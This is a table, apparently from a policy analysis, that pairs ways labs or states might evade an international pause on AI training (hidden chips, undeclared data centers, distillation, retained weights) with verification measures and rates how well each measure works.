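| Renaming a model or splitting its training run | Compute count that covers the whole model lineage | Good, if the logs are genuine |
| Moving work to a sister company or contractor | Adding affiliates' and contractors' compute together, and auditing payments | Good within one country, partial abroad |
| Halting releases but continuing to train | Embedded evaluators who can see the job queue | Good, if they have full access |
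| Using a small share of a declared site's chips | Random re-runs and a tally of chip-hours | Partial, until rivals have computers they both trust |
| Labelling capability research as safety work | Code review or compulsory publication | Partial |
| Building a large undeclared data center | Chip registry, satellite images and challenge inspections | Good without concealment, partial with it |
| Spreading a run over small undeclared sites | Chip registry and whistleblowers | Partial |
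| Using chips hidden before registration | Sales records and national intelligence | Partial |
| Training on chips sold as inference-only | Factory inspections and attempts by a red team to train on them | Partial, and largely untested |
| Distilling a stronger model | Limits on access to its answers | **No good measure** |
| Developing better algorithms on a few chips | Staff interviews, and code review at declared sites | **No good measure** at secret sites |
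| Saving discoveries or data for the end of the pause | Staff interviews | **No good measure** |
| Improving a finished model with tools and other software | Capability tests | **No good measure** for models kept secret |
| Keeping or copying forbidden weights | Watching for large-scale use | **No good measure** for stored copies |
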